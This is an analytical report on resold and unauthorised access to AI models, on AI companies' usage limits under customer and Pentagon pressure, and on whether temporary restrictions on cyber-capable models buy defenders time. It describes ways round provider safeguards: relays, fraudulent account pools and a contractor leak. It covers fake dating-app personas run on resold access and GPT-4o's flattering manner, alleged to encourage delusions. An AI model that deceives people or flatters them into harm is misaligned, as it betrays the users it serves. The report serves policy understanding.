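Chainalysis surveyed 100 resellers and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. The share of sales paid for in cryptocurrency may be different. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are Chinese rise in the days after an American company releases a new model. Buyers may want the newest model, but Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the reason. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

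### Who buys, and what they get

Some of the customers are academics. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where the official services are restricted, and they probably wanted an ordinary model for ordinary research.

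Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a Chinese app studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the fake personalities exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them civilian science. Anthropic selected notable cases to publish, so they can't be used to estimate what share of buyers are criminals.

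The biggest known buyers are Chinese AI labs that want to train their own models on another model's answers, which is called distillation. A White House memo quoted by Lawfare refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" used for this.

Buyers often can't tell which model is answering them. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of the 17 resellers, using questions that different models tend to answer in recognisably different ways. Eleven failed the identity check, another three differed substantially from the official version, and the other ten looked genuine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

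A failed check is strong evidence that a service swapped models only when the answers match another particular model, and even then it isn't proof. The other 14 resellers may be better or worse. But a scientist who used one of the failing services may have published results about the wrong model. A customer who was cheated can do little about it. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the study was written up.

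Anthropic alleges that the reverse also happens. It says Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days in 2026 and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, those customers may have received a better model than they had chosen, but Moonshot also sent their data to an American company. One of them, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had sent working passwords and internal code.

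According to Anthropic, smaller resellers often save their customers' conversations without permission and sell them to labs for training.

### How outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company wanted defenders to have it first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations. TechSpot's figure of about 150 may include organisations that joined later.

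Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day it was announced. The channel's members hunted for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source, plus documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access itself seems well established. At least some of it came through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

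Nobody is reported to have bought or sold this access. The group used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, and claimed to have other unreleased Anthropic models. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* notes that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, didn't have the model at the time.

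Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the access went beyond the vendor's systems or affected its own. Anthropic's wording suggests it learned of the problem from Bloomberg, after the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks. Two days after the first report, Fortune reported that the group was still using the model. News coverage didn't identify the vendor, and Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the full extent of the access was unclear.

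*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen". Only about 40 companies had been approved, but he thought thousands of people inside them could probably use the model.

A short calculation supports this. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. If 50 organisations each give access to one person, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. If the same 50 organisations each give access to 60 people, the chance is about 95%.

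Even Lindner's count leaves out the contractor, who worked for a supplier to Anthropic and so wouldn't have been on a list of everyone at the approved partners. To know how exposed its model is, a company has to count everyone who can reach the model, including people at its own suppliers.

Lindner also said, without giving evidence, that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. In September Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic apparently missed one group for two weeks and could have missed a more careful one. The outsiders never had the weights, so they couldn't keep using the model once Anthropic cut off their access.

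### Why a crack is free and AI access isn't

Software pirates can afford to give their work away because another million players cost them nothing. Players download a cracked game and run it on their own computers. But every request to a hosted AI model uses computing power that someone has to pay for, even if it's the owner of a stolen account.

| | Cracked game | Resold AI access |
|---|---|---|
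| Cost of one more user | Almost nothing | Computing power for every request |
| Usual price to the user | Free | A monthly fee, or a discount on the official price |
| What the owner can observe | Very little once the check is gone | Accounts, payments and requests |
| What remains if the supplier quits | Every copy already downloaded | Only the answers already received |

The cost also limits how many people one theft can serve. If a million people used a stolen key, its owner would soon notice the bill. Smaller thefts can last longer, and Anthropic describes an attacker who used one stolen key for about three weeks.

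Requests leave a trail because they have to reach the provider. Relays hide the individual customer but also gather many people's requests into a few accounts, which can make those accounts look unusual. Team Cymru passed the relay addresses it found to the AI companies. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, none of which held more than about 11% of them, so there was no single hosting firm to pressure.

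A provider can close an account immediately, and the reseller then needs another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single ban could affect several customers.

Whether bans hurt a reseller depends on how quickly they come. Suppose a replacement account costs $20 and brings in $10 a day. If the provider takes 30 days to find it, the reseller makes a $280 profit. If the provider finds it after one day, the reseller loses $10 and has to raise prices or give up. To make the business unprofitable, the provider has to catch most accounts early, but not all of them.

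An older Microsoft case gives some idea of how much enforcement can reduce account fraud. A group called Storm-1152 had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and earned millions of dollars by selling them and related tools, or pennies per account at most. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure in 2023, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. These were general accounts, not specifically connected to AI models.

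## Do AI companies keep their limits when users or governments object?

AI companies have mostly kept their limits on dangerous uses when customers complained, but several dropped limits on military use when the US government became a possible customer. OpenAI brought back a discontinued model within days of a protest in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic lost its business with the Pentagon because it wouldn't drop two restrictions on Claude.

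| Limit or withdrawal | Pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 2025 | Users' protests | Restored it for subscribers, then retired it six months later |
| OpenAI's limits on erotica | Users' complaints | Promised to relax them for adults, then postponed the change |
| Filters on Anthropic's Fable 5, 2026 | Users' complaints | Published more about them, but made them stricter |
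| Anthropic's gate around Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A comparable public model from OpenAI | Released a filtered version to everyone and kept the gate on the other |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Possible government customers | Lifted it in 2024 for the US and close allies |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use, 2026 | Threats from the Pentagon | Kept both |

These are only the public cases. A company can relax a filter without announcing it, so companies have probably retreated more often than outsiders know.

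### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT the same day, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year. Many customers had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm, flattering manner and found GPT-5 cold. A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, it restored a product its customers had liked and lost, much as buyers of *The Crew* lost their game when Ubisoft switched off its servers. OpenAI didn't relax any rule about what its models would do. Bringing the model back used some computing power and caused a little embarrassment, and the people asking for it paid by the month and could cancel.

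The same customers had less success when they complained about a limit. In September 2025 they noticed that ChatGPT was passing some emotional or sensitive messages from GPT-4o to a more cautious model. Many objected that they were adults and had paid to choose their own model. OpenAI explained the switching but didn't stop it. This is only one company, but the customers and the product were the same in both disputes, so the different outcomes probably had to do with what people were asking for.

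Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o again, but the company gave about two weeks. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though on a service as large as ChatGPT that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, and OpenAI retired the model as planned on 13 February 2026. By then it also faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide. OpenAI didn't cite the lawsuits as a reason for its decision, but they gave it another reason to retire the model.

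### Complaints about blocked uses

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. He said OpenAI had restricted the chatbot to protect people with mental health problems, which had made it less enjoyable for everyone else. OpenAI delayed the change to early 2026, postponed it again, and in March reportedly shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

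Users had persuaded OpenAI to announce a looser rule, but carrying it out was harder. To offer erotica only to adults, a company has to know which users are adults, and every mistake could expose a child to it. Many customers may want the feature, but they can't protect OpenAI from the lawsuits and bad publicity that would follow such mistakes.

Anthropic's customers complained in June 2026 that the filters on Fable 5 were uneven and that the company had disclosed too little about them. Anthropic did more about disclosure, later publishing its rules for the cybersecurity filters. It didn't make the filters more lenient, and the fix that ended the June suspension made them stricter. Users wanted Anthropic to block less, but the government worried that it blocked too little, and only the government could take the model off the market.

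Anthropic could also approve some unhappy customers for the less restricted version without changing the public model. This would remove some of the complaints from large customers, but it wouldn't help a student or a hobbyist.

### A rival without a gate

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, on 7 April 2026. By 30 April AISI, the British government's testing institute, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos in cybersecurity skill. Willison pointed out in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was available to anyone.

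AISI tests models on 95 cybersecurity puzzles at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest ones on average and Mythos 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, solved 52.4%. AISI also tested Mythos and GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Nobody was defending the network, so the results don't show how either model would do against an alert security team.

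So Anthropic's access restrictions had kept this level of skill from the public for at most 23 days. On 9 June, forty days after AISI's finding, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It had said in April that it hoped to offer models this capable widely once it had better safeguards, and there is little evidence that OpenAI forced the release.

Other factors could have influenced the timing, even if AISI's scores did not. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have limited Mythos partly because it was short of computing power. The South China Morning Post carried a Reuters report that a wider release could help Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, keep its lead over OpenAI as both prepared to go public.

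Anthropic still didn't give the public what it had been holding back, because Fable 5's filters covered most risky cybersecurity work and access to the less restricted versions stayed limited. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, although competition alone would have given it a strong reason to release the model to everyone while Fable 5 was unavailable.

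### Military limits before 2026

For several years the big AI companies had been loosening their rules on military work. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Meta opened Llama to the American military that November and soon extended access to close allies. Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

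Meta said it wanted to support American security and that the country would benefit if American open models became the world standard. There is no public sign that the US government demanded the change. Meta wasn't selling Llama to the army either, since the model is free to download, but goodwill in Washington is useful to a company that size.

Anthropic had also loosened its rules. It had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that military users could do things with Claude that the public couldn't, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's policy for them still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an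 AI system would attack without a human deciding to.

Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic couldn't access the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

### What the Pentagon wanted

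In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision and that lawmakers hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. The military may legally buy and analyse commercial records of where Americans go, for example, so the clause would have permitted some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

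The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. That is a weak reason to fight them, since accepting unnecessary restrictions would have changed very little for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's worry about depending on Anthropic was more serious. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence contractor, whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, took it as a warning. He recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that he feared "some refusal" might put troops at risk in the next operation, when the Pentagon had no other supplier.

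Anthropic's two limits had been in place all along. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance without calling the limits a security risk.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work because of possible spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that the government cannot do without it.

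Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The next day President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work.

The agreement itself gave the Pentagon little leverage because it was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

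OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept its own technical safeguards. Elon Musk's company xAI also agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Many ChatGPT users were angry that OpenAI's limits were too loose, an unusual complaint from customers. OpenAI responded within days by adding a clause against deliberately using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The change took less time than the Pentagon had spent arguing with Anthropic.

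### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. Lin found no sign that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating after the designation and had told Anthropic "we are very close here". They had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could bar a critic from so much other business.

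The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind this designation covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude, and that its good intentions make no difference. Anthropic had argued that it has no hidden switch for turning Claude off. The judges thought this missed the point, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would decide how each one behaved.

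That reasoning could apply to every AI company that trains its own models. A provider can repair a jailbreak because it can change a model for all its users, and the majority treated that same ability as a danger to the customer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, which wouldn't cover a supplier that openly states its limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Pentagon and becoming a national security threat.

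The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same events, so she and the majority disagreed about more than the wording of the two laws.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts, but Lin's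 ruling has removed the other one.

The Pentagon has replaced Claude in much of its work. In March, officials told contractors and staff to remove it within 180 days. In September, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the last classified work was about to move off Claude. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon is abandoning the product they apply to. Whether the military uses AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons depends on its other suppliers and on the law.

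Other parts of the government were less eager to leave. The South China Morning Post listed the US government among about 200 organisations with early access to Mythos, and Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on the model in sensitive areas. A supplier can more easily keep its limits when a customer objects if that customer badly wants its product and can't easily replace it.

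### Limits that became stricter

Many limits have tightened in the past two years, usually because of a danger to children or a dispute with China. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to show government-issued identification to use some of its most advanced models through its API. In January 2026 it started estimating the age of ChatGPT users and applying stricter rules to suspected minors. Adults mistaken for minors have to prove their age. Some resent this, but OpenAI has kept the checks.

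In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which play fictional characters. Parents had sued the company over their children's suicides, and regulators were asking questions. OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o after users who loved it protested, but Character.AI didn't restore open-ended chat for the teenagers who objected to losing it.

Governments have also forced a company to add a limit it had chosen to leave out. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. X first restricted image-making to paying customers, but few people were satisfied. It then said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people in photographs.

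In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. Resellers still get around the ban. But Anthropic says cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, which is more than its agreement with the Pentagon was worth.

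## Is a restriction that lasts only months worth having?

Keeping a PC game uncracked for its first few weeks can save about a fifth of its revenue, because publishers earn much of their money around release. AI companies now have roughly three to seven months before a freely downloadable model matches one of theirs. That delay can be valuable too, but when the aim is to prevent harm, most of its value depends on how other people use the time.

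### What a few weeks are worth to a game publisher

The economist William Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated sales from Steam user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its release week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with its protection intact. A crack after six weeks reduced revenue by about 5%, and a crack after 12 weeks had almost no effect, so the results support removing Denuvo after 12 weeks.

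It is hard to know what a cracked game would have earned without the crack. Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games could be badly misleading. If crackers target the most popular games first, cracked games may sell better than the others even though the cracks reduced their sales.

Volckmann argues that the dates on which games get cracked are close to random, which makes them a natural experiment. How long a game lasted depended partly on when one of the few people able to crack it got round to it. heise online's *Games* reports that neither price nor ratings explained which games were cracked sooner. If that's right, games still uncracked in their third week give a fair idea of what a game cracked in its second week would have gone on to earn without the crack.

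Crackers choose their targets, though, and price and ratings don't capture everything that might attract them. A game with unusually many fans who would rather not pay might attract a cracker early and also lose more sales to the crack. The stand-ins for sales are imperfect too, since a crack could change the share of buyers who write reviews. And 86 games over eight years can't include very many cracked at around six weeks, so the 5% figure is probably less certain than it looks.

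The study also compares games that all had Denuvo. People who refuse to buy anything with Denuvo are missing from the sales of both the cracked and the uncracked games, so they don't affect the result. The 20% is therefore the value of preventing a crack for as long as one would reduce sales. To find out whether Denuvo is worth buying, a publisher would have to subtract its fees and any sales lost because customers avoid it, and allow for the chance that the protection fails early.

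A simple formula reproduces the pattern. If *T* is the number of weeks before the crack,

loss = 0.20 × 0.794^*T*

This formula is an illustration, not Volckmann's model. The 0.794 is set so that the curve falls from 20% at release to 5% at six weeks, so only the 12-week figure offers any check on the formula. The last column applies the formula to an invented game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

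| Crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 20% | $10 million |
| After 3 weeks | 10% | $5 million |
| After 6 weeks | 5% | $2.5 million |
| After 12 weeks | 1.25% | About $0.6 million |

The revenue lost to a crack halves for every three weeks the crack is delayed. Denuvo's first version held for about a month in 2014, which would have cut the loss to about 7% of revenue and saved nearly two-thirds of the money at risk. Protection that is cracked within an hour of release, as *Resident Evil Requiem*'s was in 2026, saves almost nothing.

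### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In July 2026, AISI, the British testing institute, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how long open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones in cybersecurity. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier hosted models that they matched.

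The main test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or figuring out how a program works without its source code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched a model that was five months older.

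AISI also used its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which tests whether a model can carry out a long operation by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests, and because a model that has the skill may still stall if it loses track of a long job. AISI's overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

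AISI warned against assuming that the four-month lag would hold. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the hosted models of February, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen. The July results did not show how soon an open-weight model would match those two.

A test later that month suggested it might take a while. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation of a new Moonshot model by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but far behind the 28.5 of the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in a web browser's code, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in,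 while the leading models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' skill, not what an ordinary customer could get each model to do.

The gap closed sooner than those numbers suggested. In September Zhipu released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks without help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the research group Epoch AI reached a fairly similar result. Its report, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several tests into one index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) also puts the gap at six to seven months as of 23 October. Counting back from that date gives late March or April,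 about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the two estimates may well agree.

The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, although neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

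| Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI's internal cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

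Outside cybersecurity the lag seems a little shorter. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores the best proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177, so the lag can nearly double depending on which open-weight model a customer is willing to use.

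### What the lag is worth in business

A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to hope for a long lag before open-weight models catch up. But customers don't always need the best model, and for an easy job an open-weight model may already be good enough when a better hosted model comes out.

A joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives found that American companies were already choosing Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, led the investigation, which was published on 20 November 2026.

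Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so sales figures would exclude nearly all of this use.

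In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models could always solve, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company that handles thousands of routine requests a day has little reason to pay about 45 times as much for the same result. The company selling the hosted model can charge more only for work that the cheaper model can't do, and open-weight developers keep releasing models that can do more of that work. A game publisher is in a somewhat similar position after launch, except that the AI company can release a better model and start again.

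The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing. The chairs acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months, but that model was embedded in a larger system. Also, nobody can take away a downloaded model, an advantage that Huawei's critics never had to consider. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June because of a government order, but Zhipu couldn't cut off an American company that had already downloaded its model.

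But a company that builds on someone else's weights inherits their flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The chairs also worry about later versions. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

They want American developers to offer competitive open-weight models. That would help companies like Airbnb, but they also warn that people can strip the safeguards from a freely available model for a few thousand dollars, and criminals could download the American models too. This would hardly matter if those models were no more capable than the Chinese ones, but if they were better, defenders would have less time to prepare.

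### When the danger doesn't fade

A publisher has less to lose from piracy as a game ages, because most buyers have paid by the twelfth week, even if the publisher did nothing useful with the time. But a model that can break into computers doesn't become less dangerous as it gets older. An unrepaired flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to an attacker in the fifth month as in the first.

Delay is worth something even if nobody prepares. If criminals with a certain ability would do $10 million of damage a month, keeping that ability from them for four months avoids $40 million. But then the damage begins at the full rate and continues. The larger benefit comes from using the delay to reduce that rate, mainly by finding and repairing flaws.

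Suppose that fixes spread through vulnerable computers with a time constant of three months. This means that about 63% of the computers have the fix after three months, and 63% of the remainder get it in the next three. The share protected after *t* months is

1 − e^(−*t*/3)

That comes to 74% after four months and 93% after eight. The three-month figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

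| Time constant (invented) | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 93% |
| 12 months | 28% | 49% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% |

The middle of AISI's range for the lag is eight months for 2025, and the low end of its range for July 2026 is four. If the unprotected share of computers falls with a three-month time constant, shortening the lag from eight months to four raises the share still unprotected when it ends from 7% to 26%. That gives an attacker almost four times as many computers to choose from. So losing a few months can matter a great deal to defenders, if they were using the time.

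### The case for buying time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic made this argument for keeping Mythos Preview from the public. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 arrived.

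That is the best evidence so far that a temporary restriction can do some good, but it comes from the company that imposed the restriction. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write and release a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. We also can't tell from the 10,000 figure how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

The House chairs think the time has nearly run out, arguing that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead over Chinese models in cybersecurity. They point to South Korea as an early warning. Several of the largest banks and other financial institutions there were hacked within days of one another in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks show that criminals can use open-weight models against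 serious targets, but not that the attacks would have failed without one.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The simplest objection to buying time is that defenders may not be able to use it quickly enough. In October 2026, so many critical flaws were announced, including one in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had defended open-weight models against warnings about hacking, wondered whether that had been a mistake. Lambert described an exponential rise in known vulnerabilities that will take a long time to level off, and noted reports that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert thought the strain looked like "the system working", because it meant people were trying to repair things.

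When developers publish the code for a fix, they can also help attackers for a while, because anyone can study it to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Attackers once needed rare skills to do this that quickly.

So each fix has its own small protection window, between its publication and the day people install it. A large organisation that updates its computers every night is safer when more flaws are found. A small clinic that updates twice a year may be in more danger than before, because attackers can learn another way in from every published fix. My formula doesn't capture this difference because it uses a single time constant.

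### Who has to wait

A restriction also delays defenders who haven't been given access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations at first, and most hospitals, town councils and volunteer programmers had to do without it. Some attackers can get around the restriction by stealing a model, buying resold access or training an imitation.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this objection mathematically. Each group finds a substitute for the restricted model at a rate λ, so its chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Commey starts with λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at once would therefore also give access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

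On those numbers, the restriction holds back more defenders than sophisticated attackers. But it also holds back opportunists with few skills and little money, who have hardly any other way to get such a model. A public release would give them almost the model's full benefit. Whether the restriction is worthwhile then depends on how much damage these opportunists could do, compared with how much the excluded defenders could prevent.

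Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and found that any of the model's four policies, from tight control to almost unrestricted release, could be best under some assumptions. The recent lags in cybersecurity are also much shorter than a year. Once an equivalent open-weight model appears, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day, so any advantage the gate gives attackers lasts only until then.

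Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start before a public release, which is close to what Anthropic did. This works only if they finish their defences before the release and before attackers find a substitute. If defences go up with the three-month time constant used earlier, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, the chance of finishing in time is about 65% with a four-month head start and 78% with eight months. If attackers couldn't find substitutes, those chances would be 74% and 93%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 81% of the time, because attackers would sometimes find a substitute before the defences were finished.

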